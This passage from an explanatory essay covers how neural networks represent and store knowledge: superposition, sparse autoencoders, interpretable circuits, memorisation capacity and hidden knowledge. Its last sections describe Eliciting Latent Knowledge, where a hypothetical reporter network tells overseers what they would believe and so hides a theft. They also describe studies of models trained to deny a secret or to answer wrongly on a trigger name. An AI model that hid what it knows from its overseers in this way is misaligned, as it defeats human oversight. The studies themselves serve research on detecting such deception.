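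These failures are rare if the features are sparse, meaning usually absent. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more of the three appear together in about 3 of every 10,000 inputs. A model that gave features 1 and 2 a dimension each and ignored feature 3 would fail whenever feature 3 was present, which is 100 of every 10,000 inputs. If each feature were present half the time, both schemes would fail on half of all inputs, and overlapping would have no advantage. Most specific concepts are sparse. For example, few sentences mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

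Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress many artificial features into a few dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often present, a network kept only the most important ones, one per dimension. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, arranged in opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. A triangle fits three features into two dimensions, so each feature has in effect two-thirds of a dimension. Networks without a threshold never stored more features than they had dimensions. The researchers suspected that the regular shapes were partly a product of their artificial setup.

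In a space with thousands of dimensions, overlaps can be far smaller than 0.5, as they are for random keys in a matrix memory. How many features a layer can usefully hold also depends on how later layers read them. According to Shi and colleagues, if a single linear readout has to work for every combination of features, the layer's width must grow almost as fast as the square of the number of features present at once. With a slower method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations, the width only has to grow roughly in proportion to that number. A simple linear probe can therefore miss a feature that the activations contain.

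Rotation alone can make a unit respond to several unrelated things, a pattern researchers often take as a sign of superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two units, both units respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap.

### A connection that only does harm

If features overlap in two successive layers, the connections between those features overlap too. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied interference weights, connections that exist only because of this overlap and either don't help the model's performance or make it worse. When they trained the same toy network from two random starting points, the useful connections were similar in both runs, but the interference weights were not.

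In 2026, Anthropic researchers writing in Transformer Circuits Thread showed an interference weight in a trained one-layer language model. Everything the model computes about its 4,096 tokens passes through 256 dimensions. The researchers multiplied the model's matrices together to calculate how strongly each token directly promotes every possible next token. In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the token "E" follows "IN", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse, but it does little damage because other paths through the model outweigh it.

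The damage is also small in general. The full set of such connections numbers about 331 million, roughly 100 times the number of weights in the model. When the researchers removed the 70% with the least effect, the model's error rose by only 0.01, from about 3.3. The connections with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, but nearly half of a random sample also helped on average, so the model has far more useful connections than weights.

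Anyone who searches a model's weights for new knowledge therefore has to allow for noise. A strong link between two things that no person would connect could be a discovery or just noise, like "utions".

### Finding the features

In a toy network researchers choose the features, but in a trained language model they do not know them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that tries to find them. It was the tool that picked out the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. It learns a list of directions, usually many more than the activations have dimensions, and rewrites each activation vector *x* as a combination of a few of them:

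*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*), and then *x̂* = *Df* + *c*.

The matrices *E* and *D* and the constants *b* and *c* are the autoencoder's own weights. Each column of *D* is a candidate feature direction, and each number in *f* is the strength of one feature. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the standard training objective, which has two parts:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*fᵢ*|.

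The first part is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is a penalty on active features, and the constant λ sets its strength. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why both are necessary. Without the error term, the autoencoder could produce sparse labels unrelated to the activations, and without the penalty, it could use many small values on every input.

A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild a model's activations while keeping a sparsity penalty low, and only the first of these goals depends on the model under study. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that sparsity is a stand-in for features that people can interpret, which is what researchers want. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives an example where the two differ. Suppose a model represents "red" and "triangle" as two directions of length 1 at right angles. For a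 red triangle, two separate features incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of √2, about 1.41. If red triangles are common in the data, the lower penalty pushes the autoencoder toward learning a "red triangle" feature that the model doesn't have.

Autoencoders tend to split broad concepts into narrower features. An autoencoder may learn separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation, or it may learn a punctuation feature that stays off for commas because the comma feature already covers them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that such methods inevitably split nested categories. If so, the splitting is not evidence that the model itself lacks the broader category. Autoencoders also cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together.

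Good scores do not rule out these problems. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Researchers therefore still need to test a feature by intervening on it, even when its description is convincing.

### Loops and curves

Neural networks represent some concepts along curves or curved surfaces rather than a single straight line. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) collects evidence that language models arrange the months and the days of the week in loops and historical years along a smooth curve, while image models place colours on curved surfaces. Goodfire's explanation is that neighbouring months appear in similar contexts, so training places them close together, and December ends up next to January.

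Two directions together can form a loop. If month number *m* lies at the point (cos 30*m*°, sin 30*m*°), January has a dot product of 0.87 with both February and December and lies opposite July. Neither direction means much alone, because the position around the circle represents the month.

Goodfire showed in a small model that such shapes can affect what a network does. The model predicts the next image of a car driving in a valley, and its activations for different positions of the car form a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly along the slope. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled. Sometimes the line ran into another part of the curve, and the car jumped to the position that part represents.

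Goodfire found that a language model represents words along a curve, ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore". "Door" is at one end, near-rhymes such as "car" are further along, and poor rhymes such as "wire" are at the other end. A sparse autoencoder used 23 features to reconstruct this curve. An automatic labelling tool described one feature as words beginning with "Hor", another as the word "correlation", and others as human evolutionary history and legal labels such as "Petitioner". These labels don't reveal that the features form a single curve or that the curve has to do with sound.

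Goodfire has a stake in the comparison because it is developing its own methods for finding curves, though it also calls sparse autoencoders valuable. Its example shows that a model's knowledge may look like unrelated pieces because the tool used to study it split it up.

### Addition on a circle

A network can also use a loop to calculate. Adding three months to November means moving a quarter-turn around the circle, and the step from December to January needs no special rule. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a small network had learned to add this way.

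The network was a one-layer transformer. Given two numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and 112, it had to output the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 150 − 113 = 37. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was an arbitrary symbol with no indication of its size.

The network's first weights place each number on a circle by turning *a* into cos *wa* and sin *wa*, and *b* into cos *wb* and sin *wb*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The attention and feed-forward layers then combine these values according to two identities from school trigonometry:

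cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

Finally, the output weights give every possible answer *c* a score:

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*.

The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other answer. With *k* = 1, for example, 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. The angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of 37.

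A single circle separates neighbouring answers poorly. With *k* = 1, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998, while the correct answer 37 would score 1. The network used five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. If all five have equal weight, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the network's behaviour. The five cosines explained 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing all the other frequencies improved the network's predictions, while removing these five made them far worse.

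The network memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, but still failed on other pairs. It then developed the circular method alongside the memorised answers. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, a standard penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers, leaving the network with something like a rule instead of something like a multiplication table. Over the same period, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%.

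Nobody designed this method into the network, and few people would add numbers this way. Still, it is not an alien concept, because anyone who knows the two identities can follow it. This was also a favourable case for the researchers, because the network was tiny and had one task, and they knew the correct answers in advance.

### Rules or shortcuts in Othello

Addition modulo 113 has a short, exact rule. In a more complex domain, a network might learn the underlying structure or many shortcuts that usually give the right answer. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on Othello-GPT, the 25-million-parameter transformer that learned to make legal moves from lists of moves alone.

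In Othello, a new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps, so a filled square can change colour many times. Li and colleagues used probes to check whether the model's activations contained the state of each square. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that their nonlinear probes made errors on 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for a network with random weights. Linear probes did badly until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled the discs "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black and white.

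*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) rechecked these results against a simple baseline that labels each disc by the player who placed it and ignores all flips. For black and white, the baseline was right 80% of the time and the linear probe only 74%, so the probe was no evidence that the model tracks the board. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached 99%, against a baseline of 81%, which means that the activations contain the results of the flips.

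The model also uses this information. When researchers changed the activations so the probe would read a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step procedure in which the model updates its representation of the board and then derives the legal moves from it.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result from a different kind of test. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* examined how a trained model learns something new. The researchers gave every possible board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the model further on a few examples, and looked at its labels for other games. If the model based its learning on the board, it would give the same label to two games that had reached the same board. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello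 scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708. The trained model was also more likely than the untrained one to give different boards the same label, especially if the boards had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained another type of model to output the whole board, the boards it got wrong often had exactly the same legal moves as the correct ones.

These results are compatible with the probing results. A model can represent the board and use it to choose moves, yet rely on other features when further training gives it a new task. The original training rewarded only legal moves, so two boards with the same legal moves were interchangeable. Vafa and colleagues also cite studies that found collections of rules of thumb inside an Othello model and a language model doing arithmetic.

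### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to planetary orbits. Kepler described these orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 means no error).

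They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they used a program to search for the formula that best fit the model's predicted forces, and it found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One law made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses, and did not involve distance. The same program found Newton's law when it used predictions from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

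Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of this failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so at the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear map from the vectors recovered the coordinates only roughly, with an *R*² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. A model without accurate positions cannot calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

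Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training to make it more robust. What the transformer learned then depended on how many past positions it could use. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. When it could use only the most recent positions, it represented the gravitational force, as Newton's theory does.

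So transformers can represent gravity, and the original failure is weak evidence about what they could learn in principle. But the researchers knew that Newton's law needs only the last two positions, and they chose the short history that led the model to that law. In an unexplored field, nobody would know which restriction to choose. Kepler's ellipses also describe the orbits correctly, so a model that predicts well without Newton's forces may have learned a coherent description rather than a jumble of tricks.

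### Fractured representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue more generally in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that ordinary training tends to give networks bad internal structure even when their output is excellent. They compared two kinds of small network that draw the same picture. Each takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. The first kind came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing favourites from a set of random variations. The researchers trained the second kind by gradient descent to copy a finished Picbreeder image.

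For one of the pictures, a skull, changing a single weight in the bred network could open and close the mouth while the rest of the face stayed intact, and the same computation produced both halves of the face. The trained network drew almost the same skull, but changing its weights usually distorted the picture in ways that did not match its parts or its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call such a representation fractured, because the network builds a single regularity several times from separate pieces, and entangled, because pieces that should be independent affect one another. They suspect that large models have the same defect, and that it limits these models' ability to generalise, be creative and keep learning.

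There are several reasons to doubt that this extends to language models. The trained network only had to reproduce one image, so representing symmetry didn't help it, whereas a language model has to handle new text. Picbreeder's visitors may also have favoured networks that varied in meaningful ways, since those would have produced more interesting offspring. Gradient descent can find well-organised solutions, as when a network trained on addition modulo 113 learned one method for all pairs. Finally, the fragments that researchers find in a large model may be artefacts of their tools, as in the rhyme example.

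None of this shows that large models are well organised. The results on Othello and orbits fit the view of Kumar and colleagues fairly well, because in both cases the models excelled at their original task but transferred little of its structure to a new one. For large models, though, their view remains a hypothesis.

### Networks with few connections

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls an ordinary network "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". If ordinary training spreads even simple procedures over many weights, a different method might store them in only a few. OpenAI tried this with the transformers that Gao and colleagues described in November 2025, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest of these models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

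*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained to predict Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do it while everything else stayed fixed at its average value. They found that circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

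One circuit, with nine connections, closes quoted text with the matching kind of quotation mark. In an early layer, one hidden unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines how many square brackets should close a Python list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. The researchers predicted that in a very long list the average would fall and the model would close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new mistake is much better evidence for this description of the circuit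 than only fitting known behaviour would be.

Among sparse models of the same total size, the more readable ones are less capable. But increasing the total size while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved predictions and made circuits smaller. Sparse models still need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and OpenAI's researchers think they are unlikely ever to match leading models.

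Some of the readability may also be an illusion. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) also found smaller circuits in sparse models, but then searched for one that performed a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned the task. A sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 parts. In another task, the search often found a circuit that used a rule the full model could not have been using. These results are stronger evidence against the circuit-finding method than against sparse models themselves. The bracket prediction avoids the problem because it held in the complete model.

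*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and 5–9% in two ordinary ones can be described, which are higher shares than Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reported. Most weights still have no description, and Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that more capable models carry out complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

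## How much the weights hold and how much a model can report

Researchers can measure how much a network stores even if they can't describe its individual weights. They train it on material whose information content they know exactly, then work out how much of that information the network has learned. The most it can learn is its capacity, usually given in bits per weight.

One bit specifies one of two equally likely options. Specifying one birth city out of 200 equally likely ones takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A weight stored in 16 bits of memory can hold at most 16 bits of knowledge, and in practice it holds far less.

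### Facts about invented people

Nobody knows how many bits of knowledge Wikipedia contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore invented up to 20 million people and drew their details at random from 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 fields of study, 263 employers and 2 pronouns. Each person's details then amount to

log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits.

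Names add a little more, about 4 bits each in a population of 10 million.

The researchers turned these details into short biographies and trained language models only on these. If a trained model gives the correct details of a person a probability of *p*, it still lacks log₂(1/*p*) bits, so it has learned 47.6 − log₂(1/*p*) bits. A model that is certain of the correct details has learned all 47.6 bits, and one that gives them a probability of one half has learned 46.6. Only the words that carry facts count, so predicting stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" doesn't add to the total.

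The total came to about 2 bits per weight. This held for deep and shallow models with 1 million to 500 million weights, and none exceeded 2.3 bits per weight. At this rate, the facts about 10 million people would fill a model with about 260 million weights.

A model stored 2 bits per weight only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training. With 100 appearances, it stored about 1 bit per weight. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell to a twentieth. It fell by only about half when every useful text began with a special marker, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page.

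Models without feed-forward layers stored almost as much as the others after 1,000 exposures, but over a third less after 100. Feed-forward layers therefore seem to affect how quickly a model learns facts more than how many it can hold.

A model can also store a fact in a form it cannot use. Allen-Zhu and Li found in earlier work that a model trained on only one wording of each biography can recite the biographies but answer almost no questions about them. Varying the wording solved this problem without using up capacity.

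"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" estimates that a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The capacity figure is a reasonable extrapolation, but the comparison is partly a guess because it estimates that these sources total about 20.5 billion words and assumes that they contain, on average, less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word.

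### Memorising random data

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed facts and language from the measurement altogether. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token then carries 11 bits and a sequence 704. Since no token helps to predict another, a model can beat chance only by memorising. For *N* sequences, the amount it has memorised is

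704 × *N* − Σ log₂(1/*p*(*x*)),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the trained model gives to sequence *x*. The sum is the number of bits someone would still need to write down the data with the model's help.

As the researchers added sequences, each model memorised more until it reached a plateau. A model with 6.86 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 sequences. Across models, the plateau was at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

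Several differences between the studies probably explain why this figure is higher than 2. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts, but their models also had to use weights for grammar and the many ways of wording each fact. Morris and colleagues used random data, so every memorised bit counted. They also trained for longer, with a million steps, enough to repeat a set of 100,000 sequences about 20,000 times. Their models were smaller too, with at most 20 million weights in this experiment. The two studies do not show how much each difference matters. The lower figure is more relevant to factual knowledge, but even that figure assumes ideal training.

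At either figure, a model has too little room to store most of its training text word for word. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 0.002 bits per training token. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, and only then got better at predicting new text. A full model may have to save space by storing what many passages have in common. Models may also learn such shared patterns for other reasons, since the small network that learned to add on a circle had room for all its training pairs.

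### More computation or fewer bits

A model does not store more knowledge by reusing its weights. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent activations through the same stack of layers several times and found that the models stored about 2 bits per weight with or without the loops. The looped models were much better at questions that require combining facts. With 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, they matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. This fits the earlier account of recall, because each extra loop lets the early layers add facts about an intermediate answer.

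People who run models on their own computers often round the weights to save memory. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding weights from 16 bits to 8 caused no measurable loss of knowledge, while rounding to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per weight.

Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested what small models lose when compressed to about 2.6 bits per weight. They asked 27 compressed models to define 429 rare English words and use them in sentences. In models with fewer than 2 billion weights, definition scores fell by 20–67%, usually several times as much as sentence scores. At full precision, one model with about a billion weights correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. After compression, it answered that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, yet it still wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

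The sentence test was easy because the prompt supplied the word and the scoring checked only whether it appeared. But the small models also lost more definitions of rare words than of common ones, as expected if they store rarely seen knowledge less securely. Most models with over 3 billion weights kept their definitions. Rare knowledge is not always the most vulnerable, though. Singh and colleagues cite a study of models with 8–9 billion weights in which compression damaged facts about popular subjects more than facts about obscure ones.

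### Judging a model's size by what it knows

If facts take up weights, the number of facts a model knows is evidence of its size. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to estimate them from the models' answers to 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some questions ask when a particular museum or bridge opened, and others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's research area and one work, institution or co-author. Li chose facts that a model cannot work out from other facts.

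Li first tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Scores rose by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size:

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(number of weights) + constant.

This line can also be used to estimate a model's size from its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The interval is wide because scores rise slowly with size, so a difference of 8 points in the score, whatever its cause, changes the estimate about threefold.

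One such cause is caution. This method gives an estimate of about 1.3 trillion weights for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but only 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to the later model declining to answer much more often, and treats such estimates as lower bounds. But an estimate for a single model can also be too high. The estimate for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, whose size is public, was seven times too large. Above a trillion weights, the line is also based on only two models of known size. The method is better for rough comparisons than for estimating the size of any one model.

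The study also found that newer models knew about as many obscure facts as older models of the same size. But on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, models of a given size improved by about 2 percentage points a month. Developers have apparently found ways to fit more reasoning ability, but not more facts, into the same number of weights.

Whether a model can recall a fact depends more on how often texts state that fact than on how well known its subject is. For the most prominent places and institutions in the test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year 47%. Almost every text about a famous bridge includes its name, but few mention the year it opened.

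### A chatbot and a brain

Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 work on distributed representations, thinks these networks store knowledge better than brains do. In an interview published by CBS News, he said that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot "knows far more than you do in your hundred trillion connections". At an October 2023 panel discussion recorded by CBMM (2023), an MIT research centre, he called such networks probably "a better form of intelligence", one that needs too much energy to have evolved.

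At 2 bits per weight, a trillion weights can hold 2 × 10¹² bits of facts. The psychologist Thomas Landauer made the best-known estimate of how much a person remembers in 1986. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes how he analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes to days later. The tests were often multiple-choice, so even a vague memory counted. Landauer often compared the scores with those of people who had not seen the material. He then divided the information remembered by the time spent on it. The result was close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material, which comes to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits over a lifetime.

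By this measure, the chatbot can hold about 2,000 times as much as a person. It has a hundredth as many connections, so it holds about 200,000 times as much per connection.

The comparison reverses if we calculate the brain's capacity from its synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Merkle cites estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which might hold a few bits. At 2 bits per connection, Hinton's figure of 100 trillion connections would give the brain 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, 100 times the chatbot's store of facts.

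| What the estimate counts | Bits |
|---|---|
| A person's learned memory (Landauer) | about 10⁹ |
| Facts in a trillion weights, at 2 bits each | 2 × 10¹² |
| A trillion weights as computer memory, at 16 bits each | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| The brain's synapses, at 2 bits each | 2 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ |

The synapse figure describes hardware, so it should be compared with the computer memory that the weights take up. By that measure, the brain still has more capacity. But the figure is based on the assumption that every synapse stores memories. Merkle points out that the brain is highly redundant and that nobody knows how many of its synapses add to its capacity.

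Landauer's figure has the opposite weakness, because it covers only what people could show on a memory test. It leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, which is Merkle's example, recognising a face or catching a ball. Much of the brain presumably serves such skills, and nobody has measured them in bits. The figure of 2 bits per weight also leaves out skills, since Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts. A real chatbot must also use its weights for grammar, programming and reasoning, so it holds less than 2 × 10¹² bits of facts.

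Hinton is very probably right that a large chatbot holds more facts than any person. Even a tenfold error on either side would not close the gap. It doesn't follow that weights are a better place to store knowledge than synapses, since people may know fewer facts mainly because they encounter fewer. Landauer measured how fast people take in information, and a lifetime of learning at that rate would not necessarily fill the brain. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would read about 6 billion words in 70 years. The model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

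### Recognising an answer without giving it

Capacity measures how much a model could store, but models do not always output what they have stored. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* with about 1,700 questions about who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label released a recording. They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2.

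They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct one if it was missing, and paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge, *K*, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score.

The score can be external, based on the model's output probabilities, or internal, based on its activations. The external scores were the probability of the model producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe applied to the model's activations as it processed the question and a proposed answer. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so the probe could not have learned these facts.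 If the internal score ranks answers better than every external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma produced "BMW" with a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" with a probability of 0.01. The full name, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 answers. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The probability of producing an answer ranked three pairs correctly. The "True" score ranked five correctly but could not separate "Volvo Buses" from "BMW Group". The probe ranked all eight correctly, but it gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.465, so a yes-or-no test with a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected every answer. The activations contained a correct ordering of the answers, which is weaker than a confident belief.

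The probe beat the external scores for all three models on all four subjects. On average, *K* was 40% higher when measured with the probe than with the external scores. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 56% of questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it. Luck could explain some of these cases, especially where there were few different wrong answers.

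This knowledge was hard to extract. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among 1,000 raised this to 23.7%. This selection often failed because the model never produced the correct answer. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, the probe's choice would have been right 32.0% of the time.

Part of the gap is the difference between recognition and recall. People can also recognize names in a list that they could not have recalled, and Landauer's figure for human memory includes memories of this kind. It is unclear how much the result applies to leading models, because the method needed too much computation for Gekhman and colleagues to try it on larger ones. Written reasoning may help a model recall facts it would otherwise miss. Li compared 30 models with and without it and found an average gain of 2.3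 points, but no gain on the most obscure questions.

### Questions nobody can check

Gekhman and colleagues could train a probe because they had correct answers for other questions of the same kind. If a model knows things that no human knows, such answers may not exist. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021).

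"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and the system chooses actions that lead to a reassuring picture. A thief could take the diamond and fool the camera with a fake image. To predict that image accurately, the predictor probably has to represent the theft, but a person watching the video sees nothing wrong. The owners therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where people are sure of the answer.

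Two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match whenever people judge correctly and differ only when the video misleads people, which is when the owners most need the truth. Harder training cases can make the problem worse, because if people label a theft as safe, the simulator scores well by reproducing their mistake, while the translator loses points for reporting the theft.

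Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many remedies and looked for a case where each would fail. Training could favour simple reporters, in the hope that translating is simpler than simulating a person. But if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours, translating could be more complicated. People could use AI assistants to judge harder cases, but they might still miss some deceptions.

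One reply is that this standard is too strict, since a remedy that fails in an imagined worst case may work on the networks people actually build. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued that different minds tend to arrive at many of the same concepts, which would often make translation easy. Christiano later proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which avoids translation. It checks whether the predictor's forecast that the diamond will be visible has the same internal causes as in trusted cases, and raises an alarm if they differ.

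Other researchers have tried to find what a model takes to be true without using any human labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues gave models pairs of contradictory statements and trained a probe to assign them probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. The training minimised

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)².

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second keeps the probe from giving both a probability of one half. The probe was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. But other properties besides truth also change between a statement and its opposite. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) added a fictional character's opinion to the text, and the probe often detected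 whether the statement agreed with that opinion.

Mallen and colleagues used labels, but only for easy questions. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), they trained models to make systematic errors whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Probes trained on prompts without "Bob" could often extract the correct answer from the activations even when the model gave the wrong one. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% on questions harder than those used for training. This is encouraging because it suggests that models can represent the truth separately from their outputs, and that a probe trained on easy questions can work on harder ones.

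*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. One effective technique was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let it continue. As with the Bob models, the researchers had planted the behaviour, so they could check what they recovered. A human simulator would pass any check that relies on human judgement, so success on questions people can answer is only indirect evidence of success on questions they can't.

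## What would count as knowledge beyond human understanding

In the story of the diamond, the predictor represents a theft that people watching the camera cannot see. The owners would need no new ideas to understand the theft if they were told about it. Other things a machine knows might be much harder to explain. People who call such knowledge "beyond human understanding" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

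### Four claims

The mildest claim is that a model holds more knowledge than any one person. Large chatbots already do, at least when it comes to facts. But people know, or once knew, nearly all of those facts, and anyone can look them up. Human organisations also hold more knowledge than any one member does. For example, no single engineer could design every part of an airliner.

A stronger claim is that a model contains knowledge that is new to everyone but that people could learn. Rumelhart and colleagues had not thought of the 1:2:4 method for detecting symmetry until they saw it in their network's weights, and then they understood it easily. In a more ambitious test, chess grandmasters studied positions chosen from the play of the program AlphaZero.

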